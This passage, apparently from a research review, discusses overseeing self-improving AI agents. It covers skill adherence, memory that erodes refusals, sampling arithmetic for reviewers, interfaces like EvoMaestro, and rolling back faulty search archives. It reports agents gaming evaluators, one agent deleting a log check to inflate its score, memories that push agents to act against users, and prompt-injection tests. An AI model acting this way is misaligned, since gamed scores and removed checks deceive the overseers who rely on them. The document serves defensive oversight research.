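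On SkillsBench, a set of varied tasks for agents with skills, the researchers counted the runs in which the agent loaded at least one skill. A language model then judged whether the agent had followed the skill. The last column of the table is the product of the first two.

| Model | Loaded a skill | Followed it, if loaded | Loaded and followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25% | 14% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45% | 44% | 20% |
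| Qwen3-235B | 96% | 35% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 60% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 73% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 76% | 72% |

The same library of skills can guide one agent in most of its runs and another in almost none. Qwen3-235B loaded skills as often as Opus 4.6 but followed them less than half as often, so a log entry showing that an agent loaded a skill is poor evidence that the agent followed it.

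In one mundane failure, Qwen3-32B identified the right skill but put the request to load it inside a larger command, which the system didn't accept. In another, it loaded a skill for turning an essay into an audiobook, treated the guidance as a finished script, and stopped when the first attempt failed, although the skill listed alternatives.

Agents also followed a skill less closely as they worked. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-32B's adherence fell from 0.52 just after loading the skill to 0.13 at the end of the run. GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 0.67 to 0.43, and Opus 4.6's only from 0.89 to 0.80. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a written safeguard, because precautions such as "check the recipient before sending" often come last in a procedure, where a weaker model is least likely to follow them.

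These rates depend on the judging model. The accompanying pass rates are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Opus 4.6 passed 17.7% of the runs in which it loaded a skill, so it can't have passed more than about 21% of all its runs. But according to another table, it passed 25.6% even before any skills had evolved. The two figures probably come from different sets of runs.

The value of a skill also varied with the model using it. On SWE-bench Verified, evolved skills added 19.3 points to Qwen3-235B's score, 4.4 to Qwen3-32B's and 2.6 to Opus 4.6's. Lin and colleagues say Opus gained little because it already solved most of the tasks it could, while Qwen3-32B had plenty of room to improve but didn't use the skills it was given. Each figure is the best result from three different skill writers, so all of them somewhat overstate the typical gain.

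### Words that the model may not use

Before agent search with language models was common, researchers noticed that a prompt's effect may not match its wording. Webson and Pavlick (2022), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 prompts for a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Models learned the task as fast with many deliberately irrelevant or misleading prompts as with good instructions.

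In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) studied prompts made of lists of numbers that training adjusts directly. They translated these prompts into text by replacing each list with the word closest to it. They found prompts that translated into arbitrary text, even a description of a task contradicting the one the prompt was used for, and still performed within 2% of the best prompt of the same length.

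Newer models follow instructions far better than those did, but agents that learn from experience still have a version of the problem. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, distinguish two kinds of experience that such agents store. Raw experience is the full record of an earlier attempt, with every observation and action. Condensed experience is a short lesson drawn from such records. They damaged each kind in turn and measured whether the agents still completed their tasks.

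Agents usually did worse when the researchers emptied the raw records or swapped in records of unrelated tasks. Garbling the lessons, or replacing them with irrelevant advice or strings of symbols, mostly made little difference. This pattern held for models from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, although larger models completed more tasks.

ReasoningBank, one of the four systems they tested, stores only lessons. On web-browsing tasks, removing the lessons lowered its success rate, but replacing them with meaningless symbols did little harm and sometimes helped slightly. The researchers suggest that the agent benefits from superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text where lessons normally go.

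The success rate is a coarse measure, since an agent might read a garbled lesson, act differently and still complete the task. Some tasks also need neither kind of experience. On two sets of 100 factual questions, neither form of damage changed the score by more than 5 points, probably because the model already knew many of the answers.

Still, the result is inconvenient for oversight, because the one-line lessons that a reviewer can check fastest seem to affect the agent's behaviour least. The raw records do affect it, but they are long and tedious to read.

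### Harmless entries that lower safety

A memory can also change which tasks an agent will carry out or refuse. Zhao and colleagues had agents build up memories from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful tasks. They tested seven models on three sets of harmful tasks, two for web agents and one for a simulated household robot.

All seven models became less safe on all three sets. On BrowserART, which has 100 harmful tasks for a web-browsing agent, GPT-4o carried out 37% without the memory and 50% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17% to 23%. That rise could be chance by itself, but a rise in all 21 pairings of model and set is hard to explain by chance.

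They print one complete prompt from the household experiments. It contains three entries from memory:

- The first tells the agent to concentrate on the objects that a task needs and avoid distractions.
- The second tells it to locate an object before using it, with a desk lamp as the example.
- The third observes that some unnecessary steps in an earlier plan did no harm.

The task that follows is to pour water from a mug onto an alarm clock and turn the clock on. A reviewer reading the three entries one at a time would find nothing objectionable. If the reviewer could see them all beside the task, they might notice that the entries cover how to finish a job but not whether to start it. But the reviewer of a memory file doesn't see the task, because it arrives later.

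Retrieving more entries at once made the agents less safe. In the household experiments, agents that retrieved seven or nine entries consistently did worse than those that retrieved one or three. This makes reviewing entries individually less useful, because it doesn't test the combinations an agent might retrieve. A memory with 100 entries contains 161,700 possible sets of three.

A longer prompt alone might make a model careless, so the researchers also replaced the retrieved entries with an expanded version of the agent's ordinary instructions. The table shows the share of BrowserART tasks that agents carried out, this time with ReasoningBank, which adds to its memory as it works.

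| Model | No memory | With memory | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length isn't the main cause. But GPT-4o wrote the longer instructions, adding clarifications and constraints while keeping the safety requirements, so their wording may have encouraged caution.

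Lost caution accounts for only part of the increase. Three annotators examined cases in which the memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In the household experiments, they attributed 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, to formatting. The agent had learned from the memory how to lay out a plan, so it could complete a harmful task that it had previously failed at.

The two papers have the same lead author, and both use ReasoningBank. One reports that the content of the lessons barely affects how many tasks the agent completes, while the other reports that the lessons make the agent more willing to carry out harmful tasks. These findings could be reconciled if text that looks like advice from past work encourages the agent to act, whatever the advice is. In that case, a reviewer wouldn't find a dangerous entry, because no particular entry is responsible. Researchers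 could test this by giving the agent garbled lessons before harmful tasks.

#### Shortcuts learned from good ratings

Shao and colleagues found a larger effect in a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and writing down strategies. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. Successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and in the remaining cases, about a quarter of the total, the agent neither refused nor produced working harmful code. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised refusals to 66.9%.

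They also studied memories that record what an agent did and how well people rated it. They wrote 40 cases by hand in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history and a new request. In a medical case, the history led Gemini 2.5 Pro to reassure a user who had been shot and suggest deep breathing. Models given these histories acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, and in none when they had no memory.

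A careful reader has a better chance of spotting the problem here. A single entry in which a customer gets a refund and leaves a high rating looks like good service, but a manager who reads many such entries together could see that the ratings follow the refunds, and what the agent is likely to learn from that.

In a simulation of 100 customer conversations, the agent behaved steadily until its safety collapsed at round 60. The timing is approximate because each check used only ten test requests. The log for rounds 50 to 60 contains an entry in which the agent granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. Anyone who knew the refund policy could have flagged that entry, but a reviewer who read the log once a month would have found it too late.

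In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 11 newer models and 40 cases. The same laboratory ran both experiments and the teams overlap, so this isn't an independent replication. For four of the models, the table gives the share of unsafe responses with the memory in place.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
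| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Grok 4 | 70% | 100% | 70% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the service cases, GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0% without the memory to 100% with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's stayed at 0%. A reviewer couldn't have judged whether these histories were dangerous without knowing which model would receive them. The sales figures are weaker evidence about memory because 10 of the 11 models gave unsafe responses in 40% to 80% of sales cases even without it, whereas Shao and colleagues had found none.

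The effect of a written warning was just as hard to predict. A safety reminder cut GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses from 100% to zero in sales but left it at 100% in service. Kimi K2's rate in sales rose from 80% to 100% after the reminder was added. That rise is only two cases, since each domain had about ten, but the reminder clearly didn't help.

Text that an agent accumulates can also make it safer. Liu and colleagues let agents edit the file containing their own core instructions while they spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They then gave one agent's edited file to four models and tried 30 attacks on each, using instructions hidden in web pages. None of the four became more vulnerable. Successful attacks fell from 53% to 33% on Qwen3-32B and from 3% (one attack) to zero on MiniMax-M2.1, probably because many popular posts on the network were about security.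 Even with the same file, the models differed, with 33% of attacks succeeding on two of them and none on MiniMax-M2.1.

### When the text gives the strategy away

A good counterargument is that a search over prompts can influence a frozen model only through words. When the search finds a strategy that the model wouldn't have used unprompted, the prompt has to contain enough of that strategy for the model to carry it out. Training the weights can produce the same behaviour without any written description of it.

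Suppose an evaluator scores a customer-service agent by the ratings customers give it. A prompt search using those scores might produce the instruction "offer a refund as soon as the customer sounds unhappy". A manager can read that instruction, see that it would be expensive, and delete it. If the company had instead trained the agent's weights on the same ratings, she would have to discover the habit by watching the agent.

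This argument is strongest for methods like GEPA, one of the search frameworks in the EvoTrace dataset. In GEPA, a language model reads the records of earlier attempts, works out in words what went wrong, and revises the prompt. A prompt that one model writes to explain a lesson to another is more likely to mean what it appears to mean than a prompt made by translating a string of numbers into the nearest words.

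In one case described by Lin and colleagues, reading the skill does explain the result. On a data-processing task, Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 without an evolved skill because it left out a filter for one type of event. It scored 1.0 with a skill written by Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and with one it had written itself. The two skills prescribed the same steps and differed in wording and detail. An engineer comparing either skill with the failed run could see that the filter was missing.

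However, this argument holds only if the model needs to be given the strategy. If it can already find ways to please an evaluator, a prompt such as "aim for the highest customer rating" may be enough to produce the refunds without mentioning them. The search doesn't need to spell out a strategy that a hint can trigger. More capable models can presumably do more with a hint, so an unwanted strategy may need less text as models improve.

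### Readable scripts that train unreadable models

A search can also keep code that trains a model. Zhang and colleagues envisage future versions of the DGM that rewrite their own training scripts, although they kept the model frozen in their experiments. SIA, which trains its model's weights once edits to its scaffold stop helping, is already a step in this direction. Kroll and colleagues' point about machine learning applies to such scripts, which show how a model learns but not how it will behave.

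Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems, solves them and trains on the results. Every model gave fewer safe responses after this training than before. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, checked them every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually. They report such declines even when the generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A reviewer could therefore have approved the script and every coding problem and still ended up with a less safe model. Additional safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

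Sometimes the training data does contain the fault, but in very small amounts. Liu and colleagues trained four models on mixtures of sound examples and faulty medical answers. Even when faulty answers made up 1% of the mixture, dishonest responses rose by about 30 percentage points in Qwen3-235B and about 24 in Seed-OSS-36B. Someone who reads 50 randomly chosen examples from such a mixture has about a 60% chance of seeing no faulty ones.

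## How many candidates people can review

A search archive poses the same sampling problem as that training mixture, because it can hold far more candidates than anyone will read. Suppose a search produces $N$ candidates and a person reads $n$ of them, picked at random. If a reader who opens a faulty candidate notices the fault with probability $d$, the chance of catching one particular fault is

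$$P(\text{catch}) = \frac{n}{N}\times d$$

If one of 1,000 candidates is bad, a reviewer who reads 50 has a 5% chance of reading it, and may still miss the problem. In one of the code-review experiments, 41% of participants overlooked a vulnerability even after the researchers told them the code contained one. At that detection rate ($d = 0.59$), the chance of catching the bad candidate falls to about 3%.

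Some searches produce few enough candidates for a person to read them all. The DGM made 80 agents in two weeks, or about six a day. The EvoTrace dataset, however, holds 10,672 programs from 121 runs. Reading them all at 15 minutes each would take one person 2,668 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

It is easier to find out whether a search produces faulty candidates at all than to catch a particular one. If 10 of the 1,000 candidates are faulty, a random 50 will include at least one of them about 40% of the time. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, use this kind of calculation to plan random audits of work at AI companies. If a share $f$ of candidates is faulty, the number to read for a chance $p$ of noticing at least one fault is

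$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-fd)}$$

rounded up. The table shows the result for a 90% chance. Bodkin and colleagues give the first three figures in the middle column, and the others follow from the formula.

| Share of candidates with a fault | Reader notices every fault | Reader notices 59% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 15 |
| 10% | 22 | 38 |
| 5% | 45 | 77 |
| 1% | 230 | 390 |

The last column is optimistic, because it assumes that missing one fault doesn't make a reader more likely to miss the next. Faults in a search often have the same cause. According to one account of the *VULCAN* experiments, all fifty cache heuristics under-reported their memory. A reader who didn't think to add up the field sizes would have missed the fault in every one, so reading more candidates wouldn't have helped.

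### Reading the winners first

An overseer can do much better than a random sample when the fault raises the score. Suppose that 1% of 1,000 candidates cheat, that a cheat has a 50% chance of reaching the top group, and that an honest candidate has a 1% chance. The top group will then contain about 5 of the 10 cheats and 10 of the 990 honest candidates. The share of cheats in it is

$$\frac{0.01\times 0.5}{0.01\times 0.5 + 0.99\times 0.01} \approx 0.34$$

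or about a third. Someone who reads those 15 candidates covers half of all the cheats. Someone who reads 15 at random would have to do so about seven times, on average, to come across one.

The advantage depends on how much the cheating helps. If a cheat reaches the top group only 5% of the time, cheats make up about 5% of that group, and a reader will probably open many honest candidates before finding a cheat.

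Reading the highest-scoring candidates first doesn't change the chance of finding faults unrelated to the score, such as the double-free bug in one of the cache heuristics, because any 50 candidates are as likely to contain such a fault as any other 50. An overseer with time to read 50 could therefore read the top 15 and a random 35. On average, this covers 5.2 of the 10 cheats, compared with 0.5 for a purely random 50, and it covers faults unrelated to the score equally well.

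Cheating candidates outside the top group may still matter, because many searches keep weak candidates as possible parents. If a descendant inherits the cheat and later wins, a reviewer who reads only the winner's last diff will miss it. To find it, the reviewer has to read the whole program or the earlier diffs as well.

### Watching a run of fifty programs

People struggle to follow a search long before it reaches 1,000 candidates. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for understanding and steering a search, with a design informed by interviews.

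The eight participants were software engineers and graduate students. All read code well, and none had built an evolutionary system. Each spent 15 minutes using ShinkaEvolve's web interface to explore a finished run of about 50 programs for planning a drone's flight path. They thought aloud while exploring and then answered questions.

One participant complained that "there is lots of information, but none of it helps me understand". He could see every program and score but not what the programs were meant to do. Others had trouble finding the best candidates or said the screen had no focus. Two of them found the model's short description of each edit most helpful, but the interface made it easy to overlook.

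Before these interviews, the team spoke to a co-author who had used ShinkaEvolve extensively, a doctoral student in theoretical computer science with six years of competitive programming experience. He kept track of interesting candidates by writing their numbers on paper. To learn the idea behind a program, he routinely pasted its code into ChatGPT and asked. He preferred these summaries, which might be wrong, even though he was better qualified to read the code than most overseers would be.

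The EvoMaestro interface draws the run as a tree that grows outward from the centre. An earlier top-down version became hard to read at about 50 candidates. By default, the interface flags any candidate that scores at least 15% higher than its parent. It also groups candidates by strategy, and its chat assistant can explain a program and attach notes to particular lines. The user can suggest a change, merge two candidates, ban one from becoming a parent, or pause the search.

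Both features that direct attention could miss a cheat. A cheat that raises the score by 10% gets no flag unless the user lowers the threshold. The strategy groups are based on the model's description and reasoning, so a cheat with an innocent explanation would appear among legitimate candidates. Users can avoid this by grouping candidates by code instead.

#### What the ratings measure

Liang and colleagues then compared EvoMaestro with ShinkaEvolve's interface. Twelve people, three of them from the formative study, used both interfaces on different tasks in a balanced order. Each task started from a run of about 50 candidates. Participants rated the interfaces on seven-point scales.

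| Rating | EvoMaestro | ShinkaEvolve interface |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability (mean, higher is better) | 6.20 | 4.65 |
| Usability (mean, higher is better) | 6.31 | 4.61 |
| Overall workload (median, lower is better) | 3.08 | 4.25 |

The chat assistant got the highest mean rating of any feature, 6.42. Participants also felt less frustrated and less rushed with EvoMaestro, but they didn't think they had performed the task any better.

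All of these are opinions, although the participants also did tasks whose answers could have been checked. In 15 minutes, they had to name the three most promising candidates, describe the main strategies, find a weak candidate with a good idea, and identify any candidate that exploited a weakness in the evaluator. An overseer needs to be able to do the last of these. But neither the paper nor its appendix reports how many answers were right with either interface.

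The ratings can't fill that gap, because in the apartment-price experiments, participants who understood the formula better were worse at detecting its large mistakes. Participants using EvoMaestro could also change the search as it ran, while those using the other interface could only write down what they would have changed, which may explain some of the frustration.

#### Seven days with one search

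The same co-author used EvoMaestro on a harder problem, routing traffic through a large computing cluster. He worked for about 16 hours over seven days, and the search produced just over 200 candidates. That is less than five minutes per candidate, including time spent on overviews and steering.

He made his most instructive find after the first 92 candidates. He read in a model-written overview that the best programs had adopted adaptive limits on their number of attempts, and wondered whether they were using their full 50 seconds of running time. The evaluation records showed that the slowest took 20 seconds. He told the model to keep searching until just before the deadline, and the score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. Merging the result's parent with another strategy raised it to 45,000, and it eventually reached 45,800.

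The co-author who guided the search used the summary well, taking from it a question he could check against recorded running times. He wrote no code during the week. However, nobody ran the same search unattended for comparison, so the extra points may not be due to his guidance. As a co-author, he also had more reason than most users to persist.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that results with 50 or 200 candidates don't show that the interface would work with thousands. Displaying that many might require collapsing whole branches of the tree. They also warn that generated explanations can be plausible but wrong, and that experts may miss the errors, especially outside their field.

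### Comparing versions of a skill

A skill library usually has fewer versions to read than a program search, but each version affects many tasks. A new instruction may fix one task and break another, so a developer judging it has to compare the text, the agent's actions and the results before and after the change.

*SKILLLENS* (Yan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for these comparisons. The interface lists the test cases that improved or got worse between two versions, and lets the developer open the skill's diff, the agent's log and both outputs for any case. It labels each item as a recorded event, a reconstruction or a model's suggestion. It also distinguishes skills that entered the agent's context from skills the agent carried out, which matters because agents often load skills without following them.

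Twenty people with relevant experience took part in a test. Ten used SkillLens, and the other ten used tables, raw records and a chat assistant. They received eight versions of a web-search skill and the results on 100 questions. Each person had 40 minutes to pick a change in performance, explain it with evidence, revise a skill, run the revision several times, and decide whether to keep it.

| Result | SkillLens | Tables and chat |
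|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Median time, if completed | 26 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Top score for quality of evidence | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| High confidence in their explanation | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mean usability score (out of 100) | 70.0 | 47.25 |

Unlike the EvoMaestro study, this one scored people's work. Two coders checked whether the evidence was traceable and whether the conclusion went beyond it. The groups scored almost the same, although a three-point scale would hide small differences.

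The two groups differed far more in confidence than in the quality of their evidence. Six people in the comparison group produced top-scoring evidence, but none of them trusted their explanation much, so they may have been underconfident. With SkillLens, seven people produced top-scoring evidence and seven were confident. The paper gives only the totals, so some of the confident people may have been wrong.

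People using SkillLens also checked whether a revision had made other cases better or worse before keeping it. Several people in the comparison group kept a revision because it fixed the case they had been looking at, while a larger pattern of errors remained. Yan and colleagues don't claim that SkillLens led to better skills, and they studied only one family of skills for 40 minutes per person.

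### What happened to review when output rose

Laboratory studies fix how much material people review and how long they have. At a company, the material can grow while the number of reviewers barely changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks this at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year.

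The dataset covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

During the study, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer, which He and colleagues call substantive review, fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The following figures combine the human review shares with the growth in volume, for every 100 pull requests at the start, and assume that the earlier shares apply to early 2025.

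| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. Someone must also notice a fault before reversing a change, so a low reversal rate is only weak evidence that the unread code is sound.

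This was one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and He and colleagues consider its productivity gain an upper bound. A pull request also differs from a search candidate because somebody has usually asked for that particular change and knows what it should do. In agent search, a person may have chosen only the evaluator and the starting program, so a reviewer has more to work out.

#### Open-source projects

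Bodkin and colleagues found a similar decline in the attention reviewers give to each line. They examined repositories from 224 organisations and compared early 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the 2024 rate for changes with traceable AI involvement and to 46% for changes without it. AI authorship therefore can't explain the whole decline unless much AI-written code went undetected.

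The accounts most like an automated search were 42 "fleet operators", which used automation to submit changes in bulk and merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter. People reviewed about half of their changes in early 2024 and under 30% by the end. In repositories that were active throughout, the drop was smaller, to a median of 40%. People kept reviewing about 80% of other changes without detected AI use.

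*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI in its open-source sample closed without explicit review. It also reports that contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In January, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the figure was between 70% and 90%. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers still read code at the same speed and for the same amount of time, the share of each day's code they can read has fallen to an eighth of what it was in 2024.

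HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that an automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed code change at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review as the company's new bottleneck. Neither statement gives the share of changes that a person reads.

Bodkin and colleagues collected staff remarks suggesting that the share is falling at OpenAI too. Daniel Selsam, a researcher there, wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". One remark doesn't show what happens across the company, but Selsam has the skill and access to read the code.

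The chance of noticing a fault may fall along with the amount of reading. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI were worse at understanding the library's concepts, reading code and debugging. If AI use has the same effect on reviewers in general, $d$ will decline as well as $n/N$.

### Reading only the winning lineage

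The easiest way to reduce the work is to read only the winner and its ancestors. In the EvoTrace runs, the median lineage was 4 to 6 steps long. At 15 minutes per step, reading the winning lineages of all 121 runs would take about 150 hours, compared with 2,668 hours for every program. If only the winner is used, this covers all of the selected code that will run.

An overseer who reads only the winning lineage doesn't see the rest of the search. A failed branch may contain a crude attempt to cheat, which would reveal a weakness in the evaluator that a subtler candidate could exploit. The winning lineage also doesn't show how many candidates the search tried, so the overseer can't judge how much of the score may be luck.

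A chain of parents can also leave out where an idea came from. If AlphaEvolve's model copies a trick from one of the inspiration programs in its prompt, the trick appears in the diff as new code, and a reader has to open the saved prompt to find its source. When candidates have two parents, as after a merge in EvoMaestro, the number of ancestors can double with each generation, so a candidate could have 64 ancestors six generations back.

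The lineage of a skill library or an agent that never stops evolving keeps growing, so a reviewer has to read it regularly, and as fast as the system accepts changes.

### Sampling

A random sample can reveal faults that reading only the winners would miss, and it also gives an estimate of how common they are. But a sample of any practical size will probably miss a fault that affects one candidate in 1,000, and that candidate may be the one that wins. Sampling is therefore a better check on the search as a whole than on the program the search delivers.

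Bodkin and colleagues propose sampling people's understanding instead of lines of code. In their "comprehension audits", an independent auditor picks a piece of research work, studies it, and questions the people responsible at short notice. Those people must explain the design, implementation and results without asking an AI for the answers. At least one person must understand each important part. If nobody does, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the people responsible can explain it.

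If people had lost track of 25% of the work, an auditor doing 17 random audits a quarter would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The possibility of an audit might also make engineers read more. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

In agent search, such an audit would quickly expose a team that had deployed the winning program without reading it. It would be less reliable at exposing a bad program, because a team could explain the program fluently and still have missed the cheat in its code. The proposal is also untested. Bodkin and colleagues want a company to try it without binding penalties first, and they expect the grading rules to need work.

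### Letting a model read

Models can read every candidate, which the other two shortcuts don't allow. EvoMaestro's users liked having a model explain code, and the company that He and colleagues studied relied on automated reviewers to cope with its growing volume. But a person who reads only a model's summary can't tell when it describes something that isn't in the program, as happened when ChatGPT wrongly said that a factory rule used slack time.

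A model can also choose which candidates a person reads. He et al. note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated reviewers, so the reviewers' error rates in ordinary use remain uncertain. As a rough illustration, suppose a reviewer judges 80% of cheats and 80% of honest candidates correctly, which is close to the accuracy of Sakana AI's checker for memory errors. Among 1,000 candidates with 10 cheats, it would flag 8 cheats and 198 honest programs. A person would have to read all 206 to find the 8 cheats, and the other 2 cheats would pass.

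The same reviewer is more useful on the top group from the earlier example, which has 5 cheats and 10 honest candidates. It would flag 4 of the cheats and 2 of the honest candidates, leaving a person six programs to read. But with only 15 candidates, a person could read them all and not depend on the reviewer's judgement.

A second model isn't necessarily an independent check. If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may miss a fault for the same reason it introduced the fault. Rewording the request won't help much if the model hasn't been given the rule that the code breaks, such as the DGM's rule about the markers. An operator can supply such rules, but only those that somebody has thought of.

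The reviewer also becomes less informative if the search discards the candidates the reviewer flags. The two cheats that pass can become parents, and their descendants may inherit whatever made them hard to detect. An operator can avoid this by using the reviewer's verdicts only to decide what a person reads next. EvoMaestro's flags, for example, change what the user sees on the screen but not a candidate's score or its chance of becoming a parent.

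## Keeping versions and rolling back

When a reviewer confirms that a selected candidate is faulty, the obvious remedy with readable artifacts is to roll back to an earlier version. Copying the old files back takes a fraction of a second, but it takes longer to work out which version to restore, which other candidates have inherited the fault, and what the faulty version did while it was in use.

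### What a version record has to hold

Restoring a saved copy of the source brings back the old text, but often not the old behaviour. The table lists what a full record contains and what an operator loses if an item is missing.

| Item | What the operator can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Full source of every version | Restore a version or compare it with another |
| Parent links | Find the candidates that inherited a fault |
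| Prompts, with any example programs in them | Find out where copied code came from |
| Model version | Tell a change in the files from a change in the model |
| Evaluator version | Compare scores from before and after a change to the evaluator |
| Scores and run logs | Choose a version to return to |
| Environment (libraries, settings, time limits) | Run the old version under the old conditions |

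Operators can't assume that their software keeps all this. Pelleriti and colleagues found that search frameworks log different parts of the record, so they had to write a common format for EvoTrace before they could compare runs.

If the saved record omits the model version, a rollback can make things worse. Suppose a company runs the best agent that Zhang and colleagues evolved on a hosted model, and the provider replaces that model with one that suits the agent as badly as o3-mini did. The agent's SWE-bench score would drop from 50% to 33%. An operator who blamed the agent's latest self-modifications instead of the model change, and restored the starting scaffold, would lower the score further, to 23.0%. If the provider had withdrawn the old model, restoring saved files would not bring the score back to 50%.

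*Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026) describes a system that would avoid this confusion. Its agent uses a library of skills to direct an image generator, and it labels each recorded output with the scaffold version and the generator version.

A running agent also has settings and connections that may not be in any saved file. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that raises its own time limit from 30 seconds to 60. Its settings then contain only the new value, so the system needs a record of the old one to undo the change. It also needs a record of whether the setting existed before the change, because if it didn't, the correct undo is to delete it.

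Parent links matter most when a fault has spread. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries, notes that rolling back and limiting how far damage spreads both depend on an explicit record of which version supersedes which. In *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026), old versions of a skill stay on disk, but the agent loads only the one with the highest number. To replace a bad version 3 with version 2, an operator has to remove version 3 or publish the old text again as version 4. But a superseded version can't run by accident. In the DGM's archive, old versions remain in use as possible parents.

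### A fault in the archive

Suppose a search like the DGM's has produced eight agents, and agent D removed a check from the log, much as node 114 did. The edit adds 15 percentage points to the scores of D and all its descendants. The table applies the DGM's rule for choosing parents.

| Agent | Parent | Score | Has the fault | Chance of being the next parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 20% | No | 0.8% |
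| B | A | 35% | No | 3.1% |
| C | A | 30% | No | 6.0% |
| D | B | 50% | Yes | 8.4% |
| E | B | 40% | No | 13.5% |
| F | D | 50% | Yes | 12.6% |
| G | D | 45% | Yes | 19.0% |
| H | F | 60% | Yes | 36.7% |

The company deploys H, the top scorer, and a reviewer later finds the fault in it. Restoring H's parent, F, doesn't help because F has the same fault. Going back to B, the last sound ancestor, gives users a sound agent.

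But the search is still running, and it draws its next parent from the whole archive. It has a 77% chance of choosing one of the four faulty agents. Deleting D, where the fault began, only lowers this to about 75%, because D's descendants are still in the archive. Waiting for the search to stop choosing them won't work either, because the DGM never reduces an archived agent's chance of being chosen to zero. In the DGM's real run on SWE-bench, Zhang and colleagues identify node 24 as a key innovation that many later agents built on. A fault in a node like that would have spread widely because the node was otherwise so useful.

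To clean up the archive, the operator first has to trace the fault by running a test that detects it on H's ancestors until they find the earliest faulty one. In a long lineage, it saves time to test the middle version, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. Six tests are enough for 64 versions. This method assumes that the fault stayed in the code once it entered, but searches often delete lines and later restore them. In a lineage of five or six steps, testing every version is safer. The operator then lists all of D's descendants, along with any agent whose prompt included code from one of them, since the model may have copied the fault across.

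The next step is to quarantine those agents so that the search can't choose them as parents or show them to the model as examples. Of the tools described so far, the "Ban" command that Liang and colleagues built into EvoMaestro comes closest to this. Deleting the files would be a mistake, because investigators need them as evidence and F's parent link would break.

Finally, the operator corrects the evaluator and re-scores the affected agents. Re-scoring can't replace quarantine, because even with the extra 15 points removed from D, F, G and H, the search would still choose one of them as the next parent 58% of the time.

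After correction, H's score falls to 45%, which is still better than E's 40%, so H's lineage contains some real improvements worth saving. An engineer can restore the missing check in H, score the repaired version, and add it to the archive as a new agent.

Some sound agents may also need re-scoring, because a faulty agent with an inflated score can push a sound one out of the top two, and the DGM then doesn't fully evaluate it.

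No team appears to have published measurements of this kind of clean-up on a real search. The DGM's ethics statement mentions rollback but gives no example.

### Undoing one change and keeping the later ones

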